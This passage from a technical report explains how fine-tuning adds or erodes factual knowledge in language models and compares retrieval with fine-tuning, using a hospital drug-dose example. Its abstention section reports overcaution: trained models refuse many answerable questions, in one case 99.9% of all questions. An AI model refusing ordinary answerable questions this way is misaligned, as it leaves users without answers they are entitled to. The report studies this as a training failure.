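Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer representations, weighted by the model's current probability for each answer. The last factor measures how much the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, and after enough such steps "Greece" can overtake "Italy". The model forgets a fact sooner if the right answer started only slightly ahead, which fits the larger loss on "maybe known" facts.

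Over M new facts, many of these changes cancel out, and what remains grows with

√(M · average squared overlap)

By this formula, a hundredfold increase in the number of facts would do about as much harm as a tenfold increase in overlap. It is only a rough guide. With the similarities in the table, it would predict more harm from a million random identifiers than from 10,000 name-like places, but the experiment showed the reverse. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that the formula predicts which conditions do more harm, not how much.

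Drug names may be especially prone to interference because drugs of the same class often share a word ending. Fine-tuning a model on one new drug could therefore make its output about other drugs in that class less accurate, and these are also the drugs a nurse is most likely to confuse with the new one.

### Weaker attention to the name in the question

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, looked for the cause in attention. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university, and used continued pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those 2,000 people and tested it on the other 1,000.

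Replacing the birth-year questions in the training data with ones about people the model had never encountered lowered its accuracy on the test group's birth years to 25.2%, from 54.9% when all the training facts were known. Accuracy on the other three kinds of fact fell by about 3 points or less. The damage was much smaller when the training data also contained some known birth years. If the hospital trains a model on new doses, it should therefore include doses that the model can already state correctly.

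Dang and colleagues also measured the model's attention to the person's name as it produced the first token of the answer. As the share of unknown facts rose, this attention weakened and accuracy fell. When they added a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs close to their original values, the model lost less accuracy. But on real questions from Wikipedia data, attention to the name fell further with the penalty even though accuracy improved, so weaker attention cannot fully explain the loss of accuracy.

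Other evidence points to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found in *How do language models learn facts?* that attention patterns stayed very stable while a model forgot old facts. They also reproduced the forgetting in a toy network with no attention layers. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training every layer.

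In each account, damage spreads between similar things, but the accounts differ on which similarity matters and where the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that damage spread mainly between questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 17% to 19% on reworded tasks that kept most of the original words and by about 6% on those that did not, and meaning made little difference. But Kaplan and colleagues used the same question wording for their random identifiers as for the real places, and the identifiers did little harm, so shared wording alone is not enough to spread damage. These experiments do not settle the question, but the most likely explanation is that new facts disturb associations in the feed-forward layers, and that attention weakens partly as a result because it depends on those layers' output.

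### Remedies and their price

In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model limits how far its answers can drift during training. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format. They saved a copy as the "teacher" and then trained the model on all the facts with

loss = −log p(correct answer) + λ · Σ_y p_teacher(y) · log( p_teacher(y) / p_model(y) )

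The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and training averages both terms over the tokens. The full version also rescales the probabilities with a temperature setting. Suppose the teacher gives "Italy" a probability of 0.9 and "Greece" 0.1, and the model in training has drifted to 0.6 and 0.4. The sum is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, and it would be zero if the two models' probabilities were identical.

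The table compares this with other methods on the same 16,000 facts:

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | none supplied | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Methods that instead keep the weights close to their old values recovered about 5 points at best. Self-distillation requires more computation because the teacher also has to process every training example. The constant λ also needs tuning, because a larger value protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones.

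Training only the attention layers preserved old facts slightly better, but only by keeping the model from learning the new ones. That suits a hospital that wants the model to use its abbreviations and answer format and plans to supply the facts by retrieval. The paper is inconsistent about how much to freeze. According to an appendix, training all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, and only one of the attention matrices should change. The paper's results, however, show that training all of them works just as well, so it is worth testing both.

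The evidence from real training data is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with standard fine-tuning, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. The test had 229 questions, so the largest gap between methods is about 15 answers. A judge model chose the attention-only version's responses over the reference answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for the standard version's.

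Reintroducing known facts late in training is simpler. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts alone, then on known ones, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. At 20%, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even at 5%, finishing with known facts worked much better than mixing the same facts in throughout. It also helped with kinds of fact that the final stage left out. A team using this method should test the new facts again at the end, because the last stage could weaken the model's recall of them.

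Training only on known facts avoids the problem, but in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment it lowered accuracy on "weakly known" facts from about 15% to 5%, possibly because the training covered only facts the model could already recall easily.

### Lost ability and facts that are only hidden

Fine-tuning on one field can also lower a model's scores outside it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. Its score on new medical questions rose by only about one point, to 59.4%, while its score on TriviaQA fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. It did as well as before on general multiple-choice questions.

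Most of the TriviaQA loss came from the form of the model's answers rather than from lost knowledge. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before the training and got wrong afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the answer was too long or in the wrong format for the automatic grader. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model answered 90% of the 300 correctly again. Format does not explain the loss that Kaplan and colleagues measured, because their model lost no accuracy when they trained it in the same format on known facts alone.

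Chen and colleagues' remedy is a form of self-distillation that compares the model with its original version on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. It raised the TriviaQA score to 51.6%, recovering a little over a third of the loss. Training on those passages as ordinary text lowered the score to 32.9%. The smallest model they tested, with 3 billion weights, scored 30.6% before medical training and 1.0% after it, and the remedy raised its score only to 9.0%.

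Fine-tuning can also temporarily hide facts. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on two groups of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts resembled those of only one group. Accuracy on the other group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then slowly declined. They traced the collapse to a shift that moved the representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards answers common in the new data. Subtracting the shift prevented the collapse. The slow decline was lasting and came from changes to individual facts.

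In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the representations of old places also moved relative to one another, which is consistent with lasting damage. Harmon (2025) found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that merging the tuned weights with the original ones did not reliably reduce forgetting.

### Training a model to abstain

A team can fine-tune a model to abstain on questions it cannot answer, instead of teaching it the missing facts. Gekhman and colleagues did this by replacing the answers to such questions in the training data with "I don't know". The tuned model then answered 56% to 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it answered about 35% of all questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest.

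In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) worked with longer answers and removed claims the model didn't know from the training examples. They split each example answer into claims and asked the original model five differently worded questions about each claim, twice each. They kept a claim if the answers to at least two questions supported it and the answers to at most two contradicted it. If too little of an example answer remained, they replaced the whole answer with a refusal.

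In a test of the method on requests for 500 biographies, the share of Qwen 3 4B's claims that the evidence supported rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, and its refusals rose from 4 to 252. The number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but the number of supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561. The model's average score on four tests of general ability fell by only 0.9 points.

The tuned model also refused too often. On a test where half the questions were about things that do not exist, it declined 79% of those unanswerable questions, but also about 47% of the answerable ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, the rates were 51% and 24%.

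Reinforcement learning can make a model abstain much more often than its trainers intended. A reward that subtracts λ points for a wrong answer should make the model answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1+λ), as with the penalised score for tests. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this threshold is always 50% when λ = 1.

Training that penalizes wrong answers can make a model abstain on nearly every problem or hardly any. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a model that was right on 70% of the school mathematics problems it answered, so a penalty of about 2.3 per wrong answer made answering and abstaining equally rewarding on average. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems, about as often as before. With four times that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight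 attempts.

*KARL* (2026) describes how this "abstention trap" arises. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only wrong answers and abstentions. If the hospital's model answers the belvostat question with 40 mg three times and "I don't know" once, only the abstention has a positive advantage. After many such groups, the model abstains on questions it could have learned to answer.

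Models that search have the same problem. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), adding examples of refusals to supervised fine-tuning left refusal rates at 10% to 13%, but reinforcement learning from scratch with a reward of just 0.05 for refusing led to refusals on 99.9% of questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports better control, with the size of the abstention reward setting the balance between accuracy and hallucination. A team should therefore try several values and watch the abstention rate throughout training.

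### Checks that reveal the damage

The hospital can find most of this damage if it records what the model knows before training. It should ask the original model several hundred questions outside the training data, each with several prompts, and note which it answers correctly always, sometimes or never. The most useful questions are about drugs whose names or uses resemble those in the training data. The questions should also cover facts that the model knows only with some prompts, since it loses these first.

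After training, it should count the answers gained and lost separately, as it did for retrieval and as Harmon recommends. Repeating the test at several points during training shows whether a loss is growing or reversing.

The hospital should check whether each answer that went wrong is false or only longer than before, and ask the question again with a few worked examples in the prompt. If the right answer returns, a better prompt may be enough. A second training run using only facts the original model already gave correctly shows whether the new facts caused the loss of accuracy. The hospital should also count how often the fine-tuned model declines to answer questions the original model answered correctly.

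Larger models also lose accuracy, though not by exactly the same amounts. Kaplan and colleagues measured a loss of 11 to 12 points in models with 7 and 8 billion weights, somewhat less than in the one with 1.5 billion. Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, their largest model, on unknown facts of one kind reduced its accuracy on that kind by 74% and on the Wikipedia questions by about 10%. Today's leading models are probably much larger and have had far more post-training, so these results are a reason to test them rather than an estimate of how much they will forget. Adding a few hundred facts with LoRA would probably also do less damage than these experiments did with thousands of facts and many passes through the data.

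The belvostat dose also differs from the facts in these experiments in that it replaces a dose the model has already learned well. The hospital should therefore also use its reworded test questions to check whether the tuned model ever gives the old dose of 40 mg.

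## Training a model to work with retrieved passages

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use a search well instead of storing facts in its weights. The hospital would keep its doses in the document collection, where a pharmacist can change them, and train the reader. The reader is the model that writes the answer from the passages. The hospital could also train the retriever to find better passages.

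### RAFT

The best-known recipe for the reader is retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT). Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, compare ordinary RAG to taking an open-book exam without having studied, and their method to studying with the book open. Each training item puts the gold passage among distracting ones, and the desired answer quotes the text it relies on. An invented item for the hospital might look like this:

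| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the maximum daily dose of belvostat for adults? |
| Gold passage | Belvostat, revised June 2026. The maximum for adults is now 20 mg a day. |
| Distracting passage | Belvostat for children. The maximum is 10 mg a day. |
| Distracting passage | Corvostat. The maximum for adults is 40 mg a day. |
| Desired answer | The June 2026 page on belvostat states: "The maximum for adults is now 20 mg a day." The other passages concern children and a different drug. Answer: 20 mg a day. |

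Zhang and colleagues used four distracting passages per item and had GPT-4 write the reasoning. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the question and all the passages. In some items, they left out the gold passage but kept the same desired answer. The model can answer these items only from its weights, so they make it memorise part of the material as a fallback for failed searches. The best share of items with the gold passage ranged from 40% to 100% across question sets.

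Leaving out the gold passage looks unwise for the hospital, because the model would memorise a dose that may change and would be trained to quote a page it had not received.

The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with GPT-3.5 for comparison. PubMedQA contains yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, and the other three datasets contain questions that require finding the right command from a software library.

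| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with passages, untrained | 58.8% | 0.03% | 26.4% | 8.6% | 43.1% |
| Llama trained on questions and answers, closed-book | 59.7% | 6.4% | 61.1% | 84.9% | 86.6% |
| The same model, given passages | 71.6% | 4.4% | 42.6% | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama trained with RAFT | 73.3% | 35.3% | 74.0% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
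| GPT-3.5 with passages, untrained | 71.6% | 41.5% | 29.1% | 60.2% | 65.6% |

The model trained only on questions and answers did worse on four of the five sets when it received passages. Adding search to a model that was fine-tuned closed-book may therefore reduce its accuracy. RAFT avoids this by including passages in the training. But on two of the software sets, RAFT was barely better than closed-book training, and on HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning did better than RAFT. Zhang and colleagues tested RAFT only on the document collections it was trained on.

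Part of the improvement is in the form of the answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute Llama's low scores to answers in a different style from the reference answers, so a score of 0.03% does not mean that Llama could not read the passages.

An experiment in *Revisiting Robust RAG* (2025) helps show how much of the gain comes from better reading. Ding, Tao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with different kinds of passage and tested every version with the top five search results. Across four question sets, the untrained model's answers matched the reference wording exactly 34.8% of the time. Training with gold passages raised this to 46.0%, training with a random passage from the question's search results raised it to 48.3%, and even training with passages from a search on a different question raised it to 45.9%. Passages on a different question can hardly teach a model to find the answer in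 a text, so most of the gain probably came from learning how to phrase a short answer.

### Readers that answer without evidence

RAFT's training items always contain an answer, so the model gets no practice in abstaining. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested three readers trained similarly, with a mixture of useful and useless passages. On questions that the model could not answer without passages and whose passages lacked the answer, two of the readers never abstained, even when told to do so if they did not know. The third abstained on 10% of these questions.

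Like the trained models, the original Llama models never abstained on these questions. Sun and colleagues blame the training, but the results show only that it fails to teach abstention, not that it removes an ability the models had.

Their remedy sorts the training questions by whether the model can answer them unaided and whether the passages contain the answer. Direct preference optimisation then trains the reader on 10,000 pairs of a better and a worse response. "I don't know" is the better response only when the model can't answer unaided and the passages don't contain the answer. In that case it ranks above even the correct answer, because the model would be guessing. After this training, the three readers abstained on 57% to 68% of the questions they could not answer.

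The drawback was some lost answers. For the reader based on Llama 2 7B, more than a third of the abstentions were on questions that the model or the passages could have answered. When only the passages contained the answer, its accuracy fell from 61.7% to 52.8%. When the hospital builds RAFT items, it could likewise make "I don't know" the desired answer wherever it leaves out the gold passage.

### Learning when and what to search

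A model trained with RAFT still receives whatever one search returns. *Self-RAG* (2023) describes a model that also decides whether to search. It writes four kinds of special marker tokens as part of its text. One kind requests a search, and the other three rate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports what the model has just written, and how useful the answer is. *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) describes how a separate critic model inserted these markers into more than 150,000 training examples. The trained model then writes the markers without the critic.

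Good demonstrations of this kind are hard to produce in large numbers. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) gives this as the reason researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which needs only questions with known answers. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) let a model reason, write a search query, read three passages and repeat this until it answers or reaches the step limit. The answer scores 1 if it matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and penalizes the model for moving too far from its original version.

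The attempts also contain the retrieved passages, which the model did not write, so Jin and colleagues leave those tokens out of the loss. Otherwise, if an attempt retrieved the old belvostat leaflet but still ended with the right dose, training would make the model more likely to write the leaflet's text.

The table gives the average share of exact matches over seven question sets for Qwen2.5-7B:

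| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Closed-book, untrained | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| Ordinary RAG, untrained | 30.4% |
| Search-R1 with retrieved text in the loss | 34.3% |
| Search-R1 | 43.1% |

The model with 3 billion weights improved less, from 27.0% with ordinary RAG to 32.5%. Training without search also raised the score, so some of Search-R1's gain over RAG may again come from the form of the answers. But the largest gains were on questions that need several facts, where repeated searches should help most. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, describes a similar method that also uses no demonstrations of reasoning.

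This skill did not carry over to much harder questions. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 830 questions whose evidence is spread over about 100,000 web documents. With a strong embedding model as retriever, a 32-billion-weight Search-R1 model answered 10.4% correctly, the same as Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. GPT-5, with only a prompt and the same retriever, answered 70.1% correctly. It made about 22 searches per question, while Search-R1 made fewer than two. Search-R1 had been trained on questions that need only a few searches, and apparently had not learned to keep searching.

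Reading was much less of a problem than searching. Given all the evidence documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83% of the questions correctly.

Later work trains models on harder and more varied searches. *KARL*, a March 2026 report from the software company Databricks (unrelated to the abstention method of the same name), describes an agent based on the open model GLM 4.5 Air. The agent first explores a document collection and writes questions and answers, then attempts each question several times. The researchers discard questions that the agent always or never gets right, since it would learn little from either kind, and a second model removes ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

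The training compares each attempt's probability p with its probability p₀ under the model that produced it:

loss = Σ [ β · log(p/p₀) − (score − V) ]²

V = β · log( average of e^(score/β) )

Here V is a baseline calculated from all the attempts at the same question. If the model tries a question eight times, two attempts score 1, and β = 1, then V is 0.36. The loss reaches zero when each right attempt is 1.9 times as probable as before and each wrong one 0.7 times. The loss works on stored attempts, so the researchers can generate a large batch once and reuse it, and training takes less compute. In practice, they use separate values of β in the two formulas.

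Databricks trained the agent on BrowseComp-Plus and on writing biomedical reports, then tested it on those tasks and four others, including questions about internal company notes. The agent beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it combined three parallel attempts and matched Claude Opus 4.6 when it combined ten, at lower cost. Training on both tasks together worked better on the four new tasks than training one expert per task and copying both into a single model. This is good evidence that a smaller trained model can compete with much more expensive ones at searching private documents, although Databricks chose the tasks and wrote one of them.

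### Training the retriever

A general embedding model may place a nurse's "belvo max?" far from the page on belvostat's maximum dose. Engineers can correct this by training the model further on pairs of a question and the passage that answers it. This training uses the same contrastive loss as the model's original training. The wrong passages don't have to be collected separately, because each question is compared with the passages that belong to the other questions in its batch. For example, a batch might have eight pairs, with τ, the constant that magnifies differences in similarity, set to 0.05. If a question's similarity is 0.50 to its own passage and 0.45 to each of the other seven, the right passage gets a probability of 0.28 and the loss is 1.27. Raising 0.50 to 0.60 increases the probability to 0.74 and cuts the loss to 0.30. Two questions with the same answer passage should not be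 in one batch, because the loss would push a question away from its right passage.

Many teams train only the question encoder and leave the passage embeddings unchanged, so they do not have to re-index the collection.

If nobody has labelled the right passages, a team can still train the retriever and the reader together with the formulas from the first RAG system. Suppose the right answer is "20 mg". The reader gives it a probability of 0.9 when using the new guide page, which has a passage weight of 0.4, and 0.1 when using the old leaflet, which has a weight of 0.6. The total probability of "20 mg" is then 0.42. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the leaflet to the guide page raises it to 0.50, so training on the right answer also moves the question's embedding towards that of the guide page.

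Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They paired each of two small embedding models with each of two readers, which had 7 and 8 billion weights, and averaged the results over the four combinations. The questions in PopQA are about people and things that are often obscure.

| What they trained | HotpotQA: exact matches | HotpotQA: hours | PopQA: exact matches | PopQA: hours |
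|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% | 0 | 12.6% | 0 |
| Retriever only | 11.1% | 3.5 | 18.2% | 0.4 |
| Reader only | 28.4% | 23.8 | 32.1% | 2.9 |
| Both, separately | 29.3% | 27.4 | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| Both, jointly (RAG-Token) | 29.5% | 49.3 | 41.6% | 8.0 |
| Reader first, then retriever | 30.0% | 61.0 | 41.0% | 9.4 |

The three ways of training both models scored within one point of each other, but the slowest took more than twice as long as the fastest. Lawton and colleagues recommend separate training if the team has labelled passages. Without labels, they recommend joint training if the team already knows good learning rates and the two-phase method if it does not, because finding rates for both models at once takes a lot of computation.

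Training the reader brought the larger gain on both sets, although the scoring again favors short answers in the expected form. Training the retriever added 8.5 points on PopQA but less than one on HotpotQA. The share of relevant documents that the retriever placed in its top five results rose by 13 points on PopQA but only 2 on HotpotQA, so a quick recall test on the hospital's own questions would show which set they resemble. The systems tested were basic, and adding a reranker or repeated searches could reduce the benefit.

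### When training pays

Training a model to work with retrieved passages helps weak models most. Ding and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the training passages on TriviaQA. The best and worst differed by 14.7 points in the weakest model they plotted and by 4.4 in the strongest. Models with up to 3 billion weights did better when trained on gold passages, while larger ones did better with passages picked at random from the search results. The better of two losses designed to penalise sensitivity to bad passages gave Llama 2 7B its highest average score, but the stronger Llama 3 8B did better with the random passages.

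Specialised vocabulary is another reason to train. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used real customer-service conversations from a Chinese mobile network. In one, a customer did not understand an extra data charge, and the explanation depended on "directional flow", an allowance that covers only certain apps. A prompted model could not interpret the term, so it could not use the retrieved record of the customer's plan.

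Cai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on about 1,900 conversations together with retrieved passages. The fine-tuned model supplied the requested information in 14.5% of cases, compared with about 6% for GPT-3.5 with the same retriever and only a prompt. Fine-tuning without passages reached 1.1%. These rates are low mainly because of the retriever, since the fine-tuned model reached 39.2% when given the correct passages. Both models are old, and a current one might understand a term from a one-line definition in the prompt.

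The study suggests that a model working with a noisy collection benefits from training on the passages its retriever actually returns. GPT-2 did better this way (14.5%) than when it trained on the correct passages (12.7%), because it had practice with the retriever's mistakes. Teams often build RAFT items with random passages from other questions, as *An Empirical Study of Retrieval Augmented Generation with Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes for collections with one gold passage per question. Near misses from the hospital's own search would be better practice because they mislead readers most.

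For strong current models, better search tools and instructions can replace much of this training. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave several models three tools for BrowseComp-Plus: a BM25 keyword search that keeps up to 1,000 results, a tool for paging through those results, and a tool for opening a document. They did not train the models or a retriever, but they did adjust BM25's constants for long documents.

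GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of the questions correctly. An earlier system, with a retriever and an agent both trained for this kind of research, scored 68.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched that score with the three tools, at about 3.5 cents per question. With GPT-5, the new setup scored 74.6%, compared with 58.3% for an earlier BM25 system and 73.0% for one with embedding search.

A trained retriever might still raise these scores, since Hsu and colleagues did not combine one with their tools. The models are untrained only in the sense that the user did not train them. Chen and colleagues describe OpenAI's open gpt-oss models as already optimised for search tools, and other developers probably do similar training. Raising the reasoning effort can also have a large effect. The smaller gpt-oss model answered 13.4% of the questions at low effort, with about two searches per question, and 34.6% at high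 effort, with about 24.

The hospital can check whether its reader needs training by mixing each gold passage with the near misses from its search and asking its 400 test questions again. With the gold passage alone, the model got 90% right. If it still gets close to 90%, training it to ignore distracting passages would help little. If the score drops sharply, the hospital should first try a stronger model. Training makes most sense if the hospital has to run a small model on its own computers for privacy, or if it answers so many questions that the savings from using a cheaper model would cover the cost of training.

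## Choosing between retrieval, fine-tuning and both

Researchers comparing retrieval and fine-tuning directly have reached opposite conclusions. In one 2026 experiment, retrieval more than doubled small models' scores on questions about recent events. In another that year, fine-tuning made a measurable difference on medical exam questions, but retrieval did not. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the training data, the sources searched and how answers were scored.

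### Continued pretraining compared with retrieval

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons of the two methods. They gave three 7-billion-parameter models the same Wikipedia text, either as a collection to search or as text for continued pretraining. The main test had 910 four-option multiple-choice questions about American events from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended.

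| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Continued pretraining with ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| RAG | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| RAG and continued pretraining with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

RAG beat fine-tuning by a wide margin, and all three models did worse with RAG after the extra training than before it. However, the design favoured retrieval, because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the collection, which made the relevant text easy to find. Ten paraphrases are also very little compared with the training text in the EntiGraph experiment, and Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with the number of paraphrases.

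They also tested five academic subjects that the models already knew something about, such as anatomy and prehistory. RAG beat continued pretraining in 28 of 30 combinations of subject, model and prompt, but by less. In anatomy, Mistral scored 55.6% alone, 57.0% after training and 68.1% with RAG. Adding training to RAG raised the score in 8 of the 30 combinations and lowered it in 17. The RAG scores are slightly too high because each is the best of five test scores, obtained with different numbers of passages.

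### Farm advice that fits the place

Another Microsoft study, *RAG vs Fine-Tuning* (Balaguer, Benara and colleagues, 2024), got a different result. The researchers collected 573 documents about farming in Washington state, about 2 million tokens, and used questions and answers based on them for supervised fine-tuning. The retrieval system supplied three passages per question. For 273 test questions, GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of what a good answer should contain, and separately judged whether the answer was fully correct.

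| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with RAG | Fully correct | Fully correct with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 80% | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned | 81% | 86% | 45% | 61% |
| Vicuna 13B | 72% | 79% | 28% | 56% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 76% | 75% | 32% | 49% |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 68% | 77% | 29% | 49% |

Fine-tuning raised GPT-4's accuracy score by 6 points and RAG added another 5, so the gains seemed cumulative on that measure. They overlapped more in the share of fully correct answers, which rose 24 points with RAG alone and 9 with fine-tuning alone, but only 1 point more when fine-tuning was added to RAG. For a user who needs a complete answer, nearly all the improvement came from retrieval.

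Balaguer and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on farm data and compared it with the chat version, which had already had general post-training. The Llama results therefore do not show that fine-tuning did harm.

The study also measured contextual relevance, here whether an answer suited the farmer's state. Asked when to plant trees and shrubs, GPT-4 gave the same months, word for word, for Arkansas and Georgia. An expert recommended spring and autumn for Arkansas but only autumn for Georgia. The researchers then picked 1,000 questions that appear in similar form for at least three states and removed them from the training data. GPT-4's answers were similar to the reference answers for 47% of these questions. Fine-tuning raised this to 72%, and fine-tuning with RAG raised it to 74%.

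This is the best evidence in the study for fine-tuning, but the researchers did not test GPT-4 with retrieval alone on these questions, and it might have done equally well. The original GPT-4's answers were also seldom far from the reference answers, since another 49% were "somewhat similar" and only 4% were "not similar". Some of the improvement may come from learning how the reference answers were written.

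Retrieval can also become less accurate when a collection covers several places. When Balaguer and colleagues added documents from other states, expanding the collection from 573 to 3,888 documents, the share of searches that returned the source passage in the top three fell from 81.5% to 75.0%. Filtering by state would probably recover much of that loss.

Fine-tuning can also make farm advice more complete but less accurate. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), fine-tuning raised fact recall, the share of expected facts that appeared in the answers, by 22 to 25 points. But precision, the share of stated facts that were correct, fell by 11 points for GPT-4o mini. The paper suggests that training may partly have drawn out facts already stored in the models.

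### Events of 2024 and training on the test's kind of question

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, added supervised fine-tuning to the comparison. They split Wikipedia's descriptions of American events in 2024 into 200-token pieces. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two multiple-choice questions about every piece, meant to require more than one fact. The retriever found 20 passages, and a reranker chose four for the model to read.

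| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Continued pretraining | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| RAG | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning did much better than RAG, but the researchers trained the fine-tuned models on DeepSeek's questions and tested them on GPT-4's questions about the same events. A training question could easily reveal the answer to a test question. To get the same benefit, the hospital would have to write questions about every page of its drug guide and write new ones whenever a page changed.

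The supervised models were also trained on the test's format. Yang and colleagues gave them an extra output layer that only chooses among the options, so these models cannot write an answer. For the other methods, the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The original Mistral scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps partly because a base model is poor at answering with a letter. In Ovadia and colleagues' test, which compared the probabilities of the full answers, the same model got 48.1% right on events it had not been trained on. The questions were different, so this is only weak evidence that the answer format lowered Mistral's score.

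On the physics questions in QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, Mistral scored 35.4% alone, 63.4% with RAG and 80.6% after supervised fine-tuning. The last score is almost exactly what supervised fine-tuning achieved on the 2024 events, which also suggests that much of the gain may come from learning how to handle this type of question. The researchers did not test this by training on questions about one set of events and testing on another.

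This test of continued pretraining was also weak. Yang and colleagues used the event descriptions without rewording them and applied LoRA to only two of the attention matrices in each layer. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of their model, it learned hardly any new facts. The 4-point gain for Mistral is therefore little indication of what thorough training on varied text could do.

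### A medical model without retrieval

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) has the cleanest design of these studies. It compares the general model Gemma 3 4B with MedGemma 4B, Google's adaptation of Gemma 3 for medicine, testing each with and without retrieval. All four setups answered the same 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

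| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Without retrieval, the medical model leads by nearly 7 points, far more than chance would explain (p < 0.0001 on McNemar's test). Retrieval did not change either model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but it did change many individual answers. With the retrieved passages, the general model got 156 questions right that it had previously got wrong, and 145 wrong that it had previously got right. For the medical model, the figures were 124 and 148.

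Retrieval may have failed to improve the results mainly because of the collection it searched. Buskila avoided textbooks and guidelines that might contain the test questions and instead used the explanations from MedMCQA, a separate set of exam questions. These explanations cover many subjects but are not an authoritative reference. About 96% of the searches returned something, but he did not measure how often the passages contained the information needed to answer the question. Kim and colleagues' smaller model also did no better on MedQA with ordinary retrieval, but it improved once they filtered the passages and rewrote the queries.

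A model with 4 billion weights is also poor at interpreting retrieved text, and Buskila ran both models compressed to about 4 bits per weight. Retrieval also helps less with this type of question. A typical one describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step, so the model has to combine several findings even if it has a perfect page on the disease. MedGemma has probably already learned much of the textbook material that retrieval could supply.

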